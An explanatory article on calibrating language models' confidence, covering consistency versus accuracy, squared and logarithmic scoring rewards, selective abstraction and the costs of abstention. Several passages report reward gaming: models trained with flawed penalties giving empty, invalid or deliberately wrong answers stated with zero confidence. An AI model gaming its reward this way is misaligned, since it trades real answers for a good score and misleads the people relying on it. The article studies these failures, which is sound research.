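Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. It does not depend on which option is right. Suppose a model is asked where Astrid Lindgren was born and then where Tove Jansson was born, and both times it gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.97 and three other countries 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 for both questions. Its accuracy is 0.97 for Lindgren and 0.01 for Jansson, who was born in Finland.

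On the held-out medical topics, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. Its confidence was often far too high on questions where it reliably picked the same wrong option. Its confidence also never fell below 25 per cent, the accuracy of a random guess, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

The result was the opposite in arithmetic, where the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to the choice of topics. Multiplication by one digit is close to the harder multiplication and the easy addition in the training questions, whereas philosophy is not much like physics or law.

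They checked this by testing each trained model on every set of questions. The models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medicine and academic subjects. The models trained on medicine or academic subjects followed consistency on every set, including arithmetic.

Consistency is still a useful guide in subjects where a model does well, because most of the options it strongly favours are right. This is why the medical confidence could follow consistency and still have a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy. Neither that confidence nor repeated sampling detects the errors that the model makes every time.

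### How far is far?

To measure how unfamiliar a test question was, the researchers turned each question and its options into an embedding e, a list of 1,024 numbers. They then averaged the cosine distance from the test question x to the 100 nearest training questions x′:

distance(x) = (1/100) Σ [1 − cos(e(x), e(x′))]

For each of 38,581 test questions, they also calculated whether confidence was closer to accuracy or to consistency:

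|accuracy − confidence| − |consistency − confidence|

If the trained confidence in the Jansson example were 0.80, the result would be 0.79 − 0.08 = 0.71. A positive result means confidence is closer to consistency. The result tended to rise with distance (correlation 0.49), so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

The distance is from the questions used to train confidence, not from the model's pretraining data. A question about skin diseases may be far from those questions even if the pretraining data covers the subject well. The study shows how confidence training carries over to new subjects, but it does not test whether confidence drops when a model goes beyond its pretraining data.

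During training, the models picked up consistency early. In medicine and the academic subjects, their confidence later came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this did not extend to the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned to read out how concentrated their own answers are, which works for any question, and separately learned how well they do on particular topics, which an outside observer could also have learned.

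The probe sat next to the layer that computes the answer probabilities, which might have made consistency trivial to read, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway up the network. Confidence still followed consistency, but its close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared, and its average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

For extrapolation by analogy, these results suggest that trained confidence will be low when similar cases suggest different answers and high when they all suggest the same one. If a developer added people like Jansson to the training questions, the model might learn to be less confident about people from Finland with Swedish names, but that probably wouldn't help with misleading patterns in other subjects. The models were small and answered without reasoning. Larger models that reason first might do better.

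### Why a squared penalty rewards honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write its confidence next to its answer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on the stated confidence q:

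reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the answer's contribution to the Brier score.

Suppose that an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the model states 0.6, the penalty is 0.16 when the answer is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the model states 0.95, the average is 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625. For any probability p of being right, the average penalty is:

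p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can change only the second part by choosing q, and that part is smallest when q equals p.

The gap must be squared. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y, and y had a 60% chance of being 1, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.4 for stating 1, so the model would gain by exaggerating.

A model trained only on the penalty can avoid it completely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, without the reward for right answers, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

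With both the reward for being right and the squared penalty, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model always does best by giving its best answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards have this property. The squared penalty has it only if its weight is no greater than that of the reward for being right. If the penalty has twice the weight, an honest answer with a 40 per cent chance of being right earns −0.08 on average, which is less than the model would earn with a deliberately wrong one.

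A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, also fails. When it is added to a reward of 1 for a right answer, an answer with honestly stated confidence scores below zero on average if its chance of being right is less than about 65 per cent. Damani and colleagues showed the effect in a toy task where a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, and could predict the next one or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model soon gave the invalid answer nearly every time with the logarithmic penalty, but with the squared penalty it kept predicting and got 34.4 per cent right.

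Damani and colleagues used the same logarithmic reward on ordinary questions and saw no collapse. But Tan and colleagues report that models trained with flawed rewards can learn to answer selected questions wrongly in practical datasets too.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to subtract points for wrong answers, with a penalty that depends on a confidence threshold t. If a test applies every threshold from 0 to 1, each with weight 2(1 − t), and a model answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds the threshold, its total score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward, so training on it amounts to preparing a model for all the penalties at once.

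### Calibration on subjects outside the training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which each require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to rely on its pretraining or guess. On new questions of the same kind, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only on whether its answers were right. The two models' accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1 and 63.0 per cent respectively.

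*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) later repeated the method with training on mathematics. The table shows results on question sets that differed from the training data, such as trivia, science and common sense. The two studies used different selections of these sets.

| Study, model and training questions | ECE, untrained | ECE, right-or-wrong reward | ECE, calibration reward | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, right-or-wrong reward | AUROC, calibration reward |
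|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The calibration reward lowered ECE in every row, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved much less reliably. In the third row it is barely better than chance. On the factual questions in that test, which are the closest to asking for a birthplace, ECE was 0.23 instead of 0.56, while AUROC was 0.54 instead of 0.50. The model mostly learned to state lower confidence. Its Brier score across the unfamiliar sets was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating its average accuracy of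 46 per cent every time.

Qwen3-8B ranked its answers fairly well before this training. Training that rewarded only correctness made the ranking worse, while training with the calibration reward kept it about the same. Only Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model improved a lot at this, possibly because the missing paragraphs gave it practice with questions it could not answer properly.

Lee and Lee tried to improve the method by having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, their reward penalises a gap between this confidence and the model's confidence in the answer. When the answer is wrong, it penalises any confidence in the reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE on unfamiliar sets fell further, to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54. Using only the penalty for wrong answers lowered ECE to 0.15, with an AUROC of 0.53, which again suggests that the training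 lowered confidence whether or not the answer was right.

A model can also look well calibrated on average by luck. All the models in Damani and colleagues' main test got about 90 per cent of the common-sense questions right. The model trained only on whether its answers were right stated between 85 and 100 per cent confidence on every set of questions, so it looked well calibrated on the common-sense set.

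The researchers also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. A model that gives Jansson's birthplace as Sweden with a confidence of 0.7 and as Finland with 0.6 is overconfident in at least one of those answers. On unfamiliar subjects, the totals still exceeded 1, though by less than after ordinary training.

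*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples a group of answers to each question and rewards right answers for agreeing with the rest of the group and wrong ones for disagreeing. It doesn't use stated confidence, because that varies even between answers that mean the same thing. The training pushes the model to vary its wrong answers, so it targets errors that the model would otherwise make every time. If the effect carried over to unfamiliar subjects, a model misled by a name would give several different countries when asked repeatedly. Repeated sampling could then reveal the problem, but someone who read only one answer would still see no warning.

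### Replacing a doubtful detail with a safer claim

A model can also respond to doubt by saying something less specific. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call this selective abstraction. It requires no further training, only a series of prompts to the same model:

1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. It splits the answer into short claims that each state one thing.
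3. It rates its confidence in each claim. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions and rates those too. The procedure keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
4. The model joins the remaining claims into a readable text.

For example, a model might assign 60 per cent confidence to "she was born in Vimmerby", 75 per cent to "she was born in southern Sweden" and 95 per cent to "she was born in Sweden". With a threshold of 85 per cent, the final text would include only the claim that she was born in Sweden.

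To compare this with deleting doubtful claims, the researchers needed to measure how much information a text keeps. They count how many entities of the same type fit a claim. If N people are on record and n of them fit the claim, then:

information = 1 − log n / log N

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70 per cent of the claim's information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none.

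Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biography requests and 76 questions about other subjects. An automated checker searched Wikipedia for evidence supporting each claim. As the confidence threshold rises, a text keeps less information and should contain a smaller share of unsupported claims. The table shows the area under the curve relating the information kept to the share of unsupported claims, where lower is better.

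| Model | Biographies, deleting | Biographies, abstracting | Other subjects, deleting | Other subjects, abstracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.116 | 0.075 | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.604 | 0.446 | 0.364 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.710 | 0.590 | 0.324 | 0.279 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.470 | 0.403 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.459 | 0.411 | 0.303 | 0.273 |

Abstracting doubtful claims did better than deleting them in all ten comparisons, by an average of 20.7 per cent for biographies and 13.2 per cent for other subjects. The ordered series of versions adds less. When the model could instead revise each doubtful claim however it liked, abstraction was ahead by only 7 to 8 per cent on average, and slightly behind in one case. Telling the model at the outset to be only as specific as its confidence allowed worked worse than abstraction, with a share of unsupported claims about 10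 to 12 percentage points higher at the same level of information.

Large differences between models remain. Even with abstraction, well over half the claims in gpt-oss-20b's biographies lacked support on average. Some of these claims may be true, because the checker also counts a claim as unsupported when Wikipedia does not mention it.

A user can choose the threshold to meet a target, such as at most 10 per cent unsupported claims. Using a sample of prompts, the user finds the lowest threshold at which the procedure would have made each claim correct, then picks a value high enough for about 90 per cent of the claims. In tests, the share of unsupported claims was close to the target, with some variation. The guarantee assumes that later prompts resemble the sample, so it is weakest for unfamiliar subjects.

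Abstraction suits inferences from names fairly well, because a vaguer conclusion is often true even when the specific one is wrong. Jansson's name wrongly suggests that she was born in Sweden, but "she was born in a Nordic country" is true. But the procedure would make that change only if the model had low confidence in "Sweden", and a strong pattern among names could keep its confidence high. The vaguer sentence also sounds just as much like a remembered fact. Goren and colleagues recommend telling readers in high-stakes settings when a text has been abstracted.

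### What warnings cost

A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, but it then also withholds inferences that would have been right. Damani and colleagues tested a reward used in several earlier studies, which gives 1 point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and half a point for "I don't know". Under this reward, a model scores best by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 50 per cent. If it had a 45 per cent chance of correctly inferring each of 100 people's birthplaces from their names, it would withhold about 45 right answers along with about 55 wrong ones.

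The model trained with the abstention reward also learned less about its own accuracy. When the researchers made it answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE on unfamiliar sets was 0.35, compared with 0.21 for the model trained with the calibration reward. Damani and colleagues point out that the abstention reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half. The model may also never learn to solve hard questions, because it abstains instead of attempting them.

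Training a model to state its confidence can make its answers less accurate or longer. In Lee and Lee's tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 59.5 per cent of the mathematics problems after right-or-wrong training, 52.1 per cent with Damani and colleagues' reward, and 56.7 per cent with Lee and Lee's own version. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model used 249 tokens per answer instead of 92, mainly to discuss its uncertainty. Without that discussion it used 113, and its ECE on unfamiliar sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward rather than the written reflection.

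A developer can also make a model more cautious than its accuracy warrants. The squared penalty penalises overstatement and understatement equally, but some other rewards that satisfy Tan and colleagues' conditions do not. One of them gives an answer stated with confidence q a reward of q points if it is right and q + log(1 − q) if it is wrong. For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, stating 80 per cent loses about 0.08 points compared with stating 60 per cent, and stating 40 per cent loses about 0.04. Tan and colleagues found that models tended to develop the bias that their reward favoured. A developer might prefer such a reward for medical advice, although the model would also express more doubt about correct answers.

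Warnings lose their value if they appear on every answer. Suppose a model recalls 60 answers and infers 30. If it adds "inferred from similar cases" to all 90, it labels every inference, but a reader can't tell which 30 to check.

### Rewarding a model for naming its source

Like right-or-wrong grading, neither the calibration rewards nor Yax and colleagues' training takes account of whether a model recalled or inferred its answer.

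To reward a model for distinguishing recall from inference, a developer could build on Huang and colleagues' experiments with invented people. If the training text places both Alice and Raul in Paris but states only Alice's language, the model can recall her language but has to infer his. The developer could label both answers reliably without searching a trillion tokens, and reward the model for marking only the answer about Raul as an inference.

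The model might instead learn a shortcut, such as marking every answer about languages. To rule this out, the developer would have to hold out whole kinds of fact, as Yax and colleagues held out whole topics. The developer would then have to test the model on real people whose mentions in the pretraining text have been recorded. Even a model that passed might fail on inferences it had already made during training, as GPT-3.5 probably did with "City 50337".
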